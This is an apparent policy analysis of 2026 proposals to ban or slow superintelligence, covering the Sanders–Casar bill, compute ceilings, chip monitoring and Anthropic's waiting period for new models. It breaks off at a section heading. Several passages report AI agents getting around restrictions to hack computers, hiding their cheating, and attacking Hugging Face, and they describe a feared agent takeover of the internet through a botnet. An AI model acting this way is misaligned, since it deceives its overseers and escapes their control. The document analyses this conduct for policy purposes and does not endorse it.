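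In the earlier model's terms, the permanent ban may have a low chance *q* of binding soon, but the pause is not a limit on something unbuilt, and its *q* is 1. Suppose the ban is like the limit in the earlier example, which had a 5 percent chance of binding and an expected cost of $5 billion, and the pause costs the same company $20 billion a year for two years. The pause then costs $40 billion, nearly nine tenths of the company's total expected loss. It may still be worth it, because it would delay any more capable successors to the models that escaped in the summer.

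The length of the pause is also hard to predict. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it was running within months, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. The AI department would have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay extremely well, and then write rules for a technology that changes every few months. The president could shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly and having it write lax rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

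Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. The compute threshold spares most small developers, but it would not help a hospital waiting for the next large general-purpose model.

### The precursor clause

A company could also break the law without building anything close to superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points to a clause on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. Using such a system only inside the company counts as deploying it.

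Here are five of the six, set against what existing models can do:

| Precursor characteristic | Do models of 2026 have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it | Yes, according to the sponsors |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes: OpenAI's agents did this in the summer |
| Deceiving humans | Yes, in the ordinary sense of the word: the same agents tried to hide their cheating |
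| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Possibly: Anthropic could no longer rule out serious help with such weapons in May 2025 |
| Modifying its own functions | Depends on the reading: an agent can rewrite its own instructions, but that is a long way from redesigning itself |

Much of the evidence comes from the sponsors, whose September press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason also cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a model that automates research meets the description however fast the research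 goes.

A defender of the bill could reply that a press release isn't law, and that politicians who want a ban have a strong incentive to make current models sound frightening. A judge might also use the general phrase to interpret the list, counting a trait only in a form that could plausibly lead to superintelligence. That reading would exempt a chatbot that bluffs at poker, but it would be much harder to exempt the models that AI companies use to build their next models, since that is the most direct route to superintelligence proposed so far. Reason's argument therefore seems right about the leading companies' best models, even if it proves less about the rest.

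This clause differs from an if-then commitment in what a company can do once a model has the dangerous ability. Under Anthropic's policy, the company may release such a model if it adds protections such as classifiers. Under this clause, a company that relied on filters to block dangerous answers might still possess a forbidden system, because the model would keep the underlying ability. The early summary mentions supervised removal of dangerous capabilities, but researchers cannot yet reliably remove an ability without leaving traces that others can revive. Attacking a computer and defending one also take much the same knowledge.

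The actions the bill forbids matter as much as the list. It forbids possession, so it could apply to a university laboratory that had downloaded a capable open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. It also forbids funding, so it could apply to investors. Unlike a ban on an unbuilt machine, this clause could take away tools that people already use at work.

The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it anyway. Developers know that a new model's abilities are hard to predict, so anyone who trains a frontier model takes a known risk that it will display one of the six traits. To avoid liability, they would need very cautious legal advice or a much smaller model.

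Supporters have a good reason to want the clause to reach this far. If developers might cross the line to superintelligence without noticing, a law that forbids only the final step could apply too late. Nuclear law similarly lets governments control enriched uranium before anyone assembles a bomb. Sanders made the point with a car heading for a cliff, in which "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal." The uranium comparison also shows why this limit is so much harder to accept. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so restricting it affects few people, whereas the ability to do research and write software is what AI companies sell.

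### Reception in Washington

Some people who would have to obey the bill support it. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objects to gambling on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Both could lose their jobs under the bill, so their support means more than that of a signatory with nothing at stake.

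The bill has very little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sponsoring a strict version therefore carries little political risk, because nobody expects to answer for its effects soon. The bill can still shape what candidates promise. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives see the ban as a top priority for Congress and for possible Democratic presidential candidates.

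People with quite different views of AI objected to the bill. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes it as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation, with some of the most radical measures in the history of American legislation. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' worry about superintelligence. He said the sponsors deserved credit for taking it seriously, but he declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had urged President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

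Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, responded to the early summary in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for a number of years, and certainly needs the agency, but he opposes making a ban permanent and imposing it in one country alone. So he would accept the part of the bill that is most burdensome now and reject the part that was supposed to be easy to accept. This makes sense if losing future options counts as a burden. A pause ends when people know more about safety, but a permanent ban would stay in force until they persuaded Congress to repeal it, however safe the technology had become.

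Other bills would require far less of the companies. On the day Sanders and Casar announced theirs, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, which Common Dreams notes would be voluntary. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in the fall. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is so weak that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now.

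### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September. It would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems in the United Kingdom. Because the ban would cover operation, a British company could not run a superintelligence built abroad.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two houses, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The campaign group ControlAI published their letter. The signatories also want Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies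 to seek an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing".

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills seldom pass, because the government controls most of the debating time in the House of Commons and a single MP's objection can block a bill that the House has not had time to debate. The second reading, normally the first full debate, was set for Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached the bill that day, but without government support it had almost no chance of becoming law.

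Britain would give up less than the United States under a ban like this, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The large exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London and could move the forbidden work to California. If it did, Britain would lose the jobs and the world would be no safer. A British ban is therefore mainly useful as a step toward a treaty, which is presumably why the signatories asked for both.

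### The Security Council session

On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke to the UN Security Council. Altman warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes them as pleading with governments to set safeguards.

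The company heads asked for much less than a ban. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Aguirre (2026) adds in *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the week's speeches, that they also called for better disclosure of incidents. Anthropic already tests whether its models can help build biological weapons and blocks requests for such help, so a worldwide rule would cost it little and would impose the same expense on its rivals. The request could still be sincere, since a company can want a rule both because it costs little and because it would help.

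The American government opposed even this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI "or to constrain it with new global governance structure". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. A president who sees superintelligence as the prize in a race will put the loss *L* from a ban near the maximum, even though nobody has built superintelligence yet.

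China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology and warned against dividing the world into technological camps. He urged countries to promote open-source models, as China does. Promoting them would be difficult to combine with a ban, because a government cannot recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

European governments were more willing. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that countries must now regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to make control of AI central to the G20's discussions and to seek a single set of global safety standards. Within two weeks, the British government had refused a ban at home and called for common rules abroad.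 These positions are consistent if ministers think a country acting alone bears the burden of a ban without becoming much safer.

Two days before the session, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, a position few governments would openly oppose. Aguirre welcomed the week's calls but wanted every country to enforce more demanding measures, including licenses before development and release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the research that produces better ones.

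### Banning it in one country

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The objection is strong, because if American companies stop and foreign ones don't, the Americans lose their lead and the danger may arrive anyway.

The strict limit in the earlier model had a safety value of $120 billion and an expected cost of $50 billion. If there is a 75 percent chance that a foreign developer builds the same system and does the same harm, American restraint avoids only $75 billion of harm on average, instead of $300 billion. The safety value then falls to 0.5 × 0.8 × $75 billion = $30 billion. The cost is still at least $50 billion, so the limit is no longer worth adopting.

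Casar replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." This is a good answer to a company that would rather regulate itself, but it doesn't address the worry about China, because a drug company that waits for approval doesn't help a foreign rival build something that endangers everyone.

The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls to slow development elsewhere. Sanders also urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban. If the United States is far ahead, it could pause for a while without losing its lead, and it can make a more convincing case to other governments once it has stopped its own companies. But Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company might catch up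 in about six months. A pause that depends on setting up a new department could easily last longer than that, and the American ban would continue whether or not China agreed to one. The sponsors could have reduced this risk by making the permanent ban take effect only once China adopted a matching law, though supporters who expect catastrophe would then have to wait for China to act.

By November Casar was looking for a proposal that more of his colleagues could accept. He posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which mentions the term once and never defines it, according to Reason. A skinny bill could leave out the new department and the general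 pause, and most users would never notice it. It would still burden the leading developers, because it would restrict the method they expect to produce their next models. Republicans who want to stay ahead of China may object for the same reason.

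## Ceilings on training compute

The 2025 statement and the bills of 2026 all had to describe superintelligence, and critics attacked the descriptions. A ceiling on training compute instead bans training any model with more than a set number of operations. If that number is well above the largest run to date, developers can accept it without stopping anything they are doing. But methods improve every year, so models trained just under a fixed ceiling will become more capable, and possibly more dangerous, over time.

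### Why regulators count operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the agreement to halt superintelligence, would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them. It settles for limiting compute because a developer can estimate that in advance. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that more compute generally produces a more capable model and that inspectors who monitor the chips can check how much was used.

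Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. A limit on compute also covers dangers that nobody foresaw.

Compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability, though. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that it did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted.

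### Thresholds that start duties

Lawmakers have so far passed compute thresholds, which let a developer carry on after testing or reporting, but no ceilings. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers have already crossed both thresholds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Anthropic used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, more speculatively, 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 a few months later. It projects more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2030. A threshold that covers almost no one at first can therefore cover a whole industry within a few years. This is tolerable because crossing it only means more work for the developer. The same growth would make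 a ceiling at 10²⁶ a severe restriction.

### Three proposals for stopping

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes to cap the total computation used to produce any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which an AI system may run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. One Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the speed limit would allow a single system to use about 100,000 of them at full capacity. The largest known data center has capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

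When Aguirre published these numbers in March 2025, nobody had used as much as 10²⁷ to train a model, so his ceiling would have stopped nothing. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates that one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used about 1.3 × 10²⁷, and predicts a run of 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028. The first figure is an outsider's guess, but if it is roughly right, the ceiling would have banned the leading company's best model less than two years after Aguirre published it.

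Aguirre wants the ceiling to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He relies on strict liability and licensing to deal with human-level AI that could disrupt society, because he thinks a compute limit would have to be quite low to rule it out. He also suggests stricter rules for especially risky specialized models, such as an expert virology system, whatever their size. Such models could fall far below any proposed ceiling, as AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4.

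*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors, proposes a treaty under which AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose and revise a compute threshold. Public testers would examine each model above that threshold at intervals during its development. The developer would have to convince the institutes that the model posed no unacceptable risk from misuse or loss of control. If the developer failed, its government would have to halt the work. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the institutes could also ask for a safety case, meaning evidence that the chance of disaster is below a stated figure. For comparison, American nuclear regulators aim for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

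Crossing the Scholefield threshold triggers audits, and a halt follows only if the auditors find danger. The treaty therefore resembles an if-then commitment in which an outside body judges the danger, though that body would depend on the same imperfect tests that companies use. The treaty would also need the United States and China to join. A reader of the Observatory's summary doubted that the leading powers would give up their advantage, comparing them to large polluters in climate talks.

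MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, sets a far lower ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring from 10²² upwards. It also caps further training of existing models at 10²³, because by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the ceiling and published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using those published models, but could limit how much anyone improved them.

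The ceiling is so low mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires, which MIRI compares to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. The ceiling also allows for delay, since MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect after one or two years, and if methods improve threefold a year, developers would by then need only a third to a ninth as much compute for the same result. Existing models also already seemed close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons or doing AI research on their own.

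A training run at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million. At the same price per operation, a run at Aguirre's ceiling would cost about $1 billion. Only a few companies can spend $1 billion on one model, but a startup or a large university can find $1 million, so MIRI's ceiling would restrict far more people. MIRI's ceiling would take effect at once, but the institute admits it would still be betting that nobody can build superintelligence with less compute.

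Readers on LessWrong raised two practical objections to the number. One said politicians might dismiss it because it is far below the European and Californian thresholds, though the same reader suspected lawmakers had chosen those thresholds for political feasibility. Another thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day, and no government could police training runs that small.

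The designs are easiest to compare with Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Design | Number (FLOP) | Relative to Grok 4 | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: monitoring | 10²² | 1/50,000 | Inspectors must approve the run |
| Scher and colleagues: ceiling | 10²⁴ | 1/500 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 1/50 | Extra duties |
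| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ | 1/50 | Pause until a new department has set rules |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 1/5 | Extra duties |
| Aguirre: ceiling | 10²⁷ | 2 times | Ban |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Safety institutes choose | Not fixed | Audits, and a halt if they find unacceptable risk |

### When a high ceiling starts to bind

If governments set a ceiling at ten times the compute of the largest training run so far, developers would reach it in about 1.4 years at the recent rate of growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would be 5ᵗ times its present size after *t* years, and 5ᵗ = 10 when *t* = log 10 / log 5, or about 1.4. Epoch's uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold annual growth gives 1.7 to 1.3 years.

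Growth may slow before then. Part of it has come from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because better chips and methods overtake them, and it expects developers to reach that length around 2027. If developers did not compensate by using more chips, compute would grow about 5 / 1.4 = 3.6-fold a year and reach the ceiling after 1.8 years.

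Once a ceiling on training compute binds, the leading company can no longer use its money to train with more compute than its rivals. A company that was a year behind reaches the ceiling a year later, and from then on the two compete on methods. The ceiling therefore favors the second-place company over the leader, even though both could accept it equally easily on the day it passed. The leader could still recover some of its spending by using its data centers to run models for customers.

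Meanwhile, the ceiling becomes less effective. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then about 2.1 years after the ceiling begins to bind (3²·¹ ≈ 10), developers can comply with it and still train a model that would have required ten times as much compute at the start of that period. In this example, that happens about 3.5 years after governments adopt the ceiling.

The threefold rate is very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold. The tenfold gain takes 25 months at threefold a year, 12 months at tenfold and 7 months at sixtyfold. The recent acceleration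 in pretraining loss at OpenAI also suggests that threefold may be too slow.

Some of these estimates probably exaggerate how quickly a ceiling above the frontier would erode. MIRI's sixtyfold figure measures how fast developers reach a level of ability that someone has already achieved. That is easier when they can learn from the stronger model, and under a worldwide ceiling no stronger model would exist.

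Some improvements also help more in larger runs. In an experiment Epoch describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from using the same few inventions in ever larger runs, and a ceiling would stop that part. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that holding compute fixed roughly halves the pace, to a doubling of efficiency about every 13 months. A tenfold gain would then take 3.6 years. But that estimate is for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, which are tiny by present standards, and it depends almost entirely on one change, from LSTMs to transformers.

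A ceiling might also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need compute to test them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that developing some of them requires training large models. But a ceiling restricts only the size of each run, so a company that cannot do one huge run can use the same chips for hundreds of smaller experiments. It would also have more reason to do so, since better methods would be its main way to get ahead. The ceiling could therefore speed up the discovery of methods that make it less effective.

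### Other ways around a fixed number

Developers can also use more compute when a model is running. Reasoning models give better answers when they work longer on a question, and this extra compute does not count as training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing laws with training thresholds and finds none that imposes a duty on running a model. This gap in the laws is growing because the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by an estimated 9-fold to 900-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

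Aguirre's speed limit is meant to close this gap, but regulators would have to decide what counts as one system. The largest data center could run 15 systems, each at the limit. If those systems exchange results every hour, they may together do what the limit is meant to prevent. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that dangerous amounts of running compute may be available only in large data centers, which governments would already be watching.

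Developers could also get around a ceiling by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it learned from and used 3 percent of the compute. A law that counted only the small model's own training would leave out nearly all the compute behind it. Aguirre would add the two together. If a developer spent 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the large model and 3 × 10²⁶ on the small one, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁷ would exceed his ceiling. Under this rule, a developer would need to know how much compute went into every model whose outputs it used, and companies seldom publish that. Distillation matters most for low ceilings like MIRI's, because stronger models already exist to learn from.

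Developers can also split a run over time. They might train a model up to the limit, then enlarge it or train it further and call the result a new project. Aguirre counts every stage toward one total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, so a separate allowance for it can look harmless. MIRI would cap improvements to old models at 10²³ FLOP, which is 1 percent of a 10²⁵ FLOP run and would still permit ordinary fine-tuning of a model that size.

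Finally, developers can split a run among many sites. MIRI would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and one such cluster would need 730 days at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If 100 of them worked together with no loss of efficiency, they could reach it in about a week, with chips that cost about $50 million in 2025. The same 100 clusters would need 20 years to reach Aguirre's ceiling. Splitting therefore threatens a low ceiling much more than a high one. Slow connections between sites still waste time, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning, the usual way to train reasoning models, requires chips to exchange updates less often.

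### Lowering the number

The simplest response to better training methods is to lower the ceiling. The European Commission can already revise the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the numbers immediately in an emergency, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would require both the United States and China to agree. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of tests to decide how far to lower the ceiling. If a new model matched the previous best with half the compute, regulators would know that the old ceiling was now too high.

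A ceiling that falls over time is much harder to accept than a fixed one. If it started at ten times the largest run and fell threefold a year, the largest runs would reach it after about 10 months instead of 17. After three years it would be at 10/27 of today's largest run, so developers could not lawfully repeat that run. They could keep their old models, but they could no longer count on better methods to give customers a more capable one. Investors would also have to worry that a data center would be too large for any legal training run by the time it opened.

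Regulators could still fall behind. If they lowered the ceiling threefold each year while training methods became ten times as efficient each year, then after two years the ceiling would permit models equivalent to those trained with about 11 times the compute they intended, since (10/3)² ≈ 11. To allow for this, they would need to set the ceiling even lower as a safety margin.

### Watching the chips

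Enforcing a ceiling also requires some way to detect runs that exceed it, which is easier when the ceiling is high. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the training compute of Grok 4, would take more than 200,000 H100s running at full capacity for nine months, and perhaps twice as many in practice. Few sites are that large, and Epoch already finds big data centers from satellite images and building permits. MIRI concedes that a run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one on 1,000.

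Inspectors who found the site would still have to learn what its chips were doing. Aguirre proposes building some of the checks into the chips themselves. Each chip would run only with regular signed permission from a "governor", probably the company that sold it, and would stop when the permission ran out. The chip could also prove its location. If it answers a signed message within a thousandth of a second, it must be within about 150 kilometers of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. A list of permitted connections could limit how many chips work together.

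These methods would add little to the cost for most users, and Aguirre thinks that existing chips have the hardware for a first version. Barnett is more cautious. Monitors have to tell training from ordinary use without seeing private data, and the mechanisms must withstand cheating by governments. Until the mechanisms can do this, inspectors would need access to the buildings, as in MIRI's draft, which requires an American and a Chinese inspector to approve each monitored run after reviewing its code and data. Companies would risk exposing trade secrets, and governments would have to let rivals into sensitive sites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted comparable inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. If nobody trusted the monitoring of AI chips, governments might have to switch the chips off and let rivals verify that they were off, and users would then lose even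 existing models.

Lower ceilings require wider monitoring, as do cheaper chips. Epoch finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, MIRI's $1 million run would cost about $140,000 after five years, even if training methods did not improve. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, while most chips are still in a few large data centers. These steps would cost relatively little and keep a later ceiling possible, but would not by themselves stop any training run.

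### Restricting research

Tracking chips does not stop people from inventing better methods. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on AI research, like those in MIRI's draft, to restrain progress for more than a few months.

This reply would burden people outside the frontier companies more than the other replies would. A university researcher who never trains a large model could break the law by publishing a more efficient way to train a small one. Regular interviews would fall mostly on honest researchers, since those who wanted to continue could move to a country that did not cooperate. Governments would also have to open classified laboratories to convince rivals that they had no secret programs. Watching people will not be enough if AI systems can do the research themselves.

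Most of the burdens of these replies begin when governments adopt them, long before a high ceiling restricts any training run. A ceiling that was easy to accept because it restricted nobody would then come with inspectors in data centers and limits on what scientists may study.

### How long a high ceiling could delay a dangerous model

Epoch multiplies compute by the gain from better methods to get what it calls effective compute. Suppose a dangerous model needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and developers reach that level in about 2.6 years. Under a ceiling at ten times the compute of today's largest run, the remaining factor of 100 has to come from better methods alone, which takes about 4.2 years, a delay of 1.6 years.

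The same calculation gives these delays, in years, for other assumptions:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Danger at 10 times today's effective compute | At 100 times | At 1,000 times | At 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 3-fold | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The zeros are cases in which developers build the dangerous model before reaching the ceiling. With Epoch's best guess of tenfold improvement, a fixed ceiling above the frontier would be nearly useless unless the danger were very far away. With slow improvement and a distant danger, a ceiling could delay the dangerous model by several years, but people would also have the most time without one in those conditions. Limits on research would cause a longer delay. In the 1,000-fold case, halving the pace at which methods improve would extend the 4.2 years to 8.4.

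If a ceiling turned out to be too high, governments could not easily correct the mistake, because lowering it after someone had trained a dangerous model would not remove that model. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

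All the delays in the table also assume that every country with large data centers enforces the ceiling. If only the United States did, a Chinese company six months behind the American leader could continue past the ceiling, and the delay would be about six months at most, however slowly methods improved.

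## A waiting period before new models help build the next ones

A compute ceiling set above the frontier doesn't slow developers until they reach it. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a limit that would apply to every major new model. After training one, a company would have to wait two or three months before using it to help build the next. Within days, forecasters had estimated the limit's benefit, measured by how long it would postpone superintelligence.

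### Why Amodei wants more time

Like Karnofsky, Amodei thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak. Studying them to learn alignment, or how to make more capable models pursue the aims their developers intend, would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. But in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that researchers can learn a lot from current models. He believes that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and companies spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

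Amodei changed his mind about the speed of AI development for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

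The September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and finally they would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. The essay gave no figure for how much anyone should slow down.

### The proposed rule

Two months later, Amodei (2026) gave the figure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a federal law with five principles. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies have used AI for years in mundane parts of AI development, such as writing code that filters data, and Amodei sees no reason to stop that. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor and the successor builds another without any human involvement or understanding. AI cannot yet do this, but he thinks it may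 be able to soon.

The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. It would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", and the only forbidden use would be work that makes future frontier models more capable. A company could therefore use the new model for safety and security work immediately, and its other researchers could keep using the previous model.

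Lawmakers would have to decide what "significantly greater" means. If they compared each model only with the one before it, a company could improve its models in many small steps and never have to wait. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, so that small improvements eventually add up to enough to trigger the rule.

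### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. In the mathematical model introduced earlier, *q* is close to 1, because the rule restricts the company each time it trains such a model. The rule is still easy to accept because *L* is small, since researchers can use the previous model and lose only the new one's advantage over it for two weeks.

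The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the models' alignment and the security of their weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

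A six-week delay may well shrink Anthropic's lead, but it probably does little to postpone dangerous AI, because research on better methods continues during the delay. A run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers discovered in November and December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

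One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic had given up anything. The commenter suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

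Anthropic seems to give up more through its other measures than through the 14-day rule. According to Constantin, it has paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve, which has already delayed some launches. Dozens of technical staff have moved from making its models more capable to working on alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the capabilities work, are following them. A delayed launch costs sales, and someone who changes teams will probably be away from capabilities work for much longer than two weeks.

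Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected the measures to cost the company little, or liked the idea of a law that would also slow its rivals, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of either.

Anthropic's rule also has a gap that the proposed law seems to close. If Anthropic released a new model to customers on the day it finished training, a rival could use it for AI research two weeks before Anthropic did. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore distinguishes rules that cover only a company's internal use from "uniform" rules that also cover use by outsiders.

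### How a 60-day wait becomes a 126-day delay

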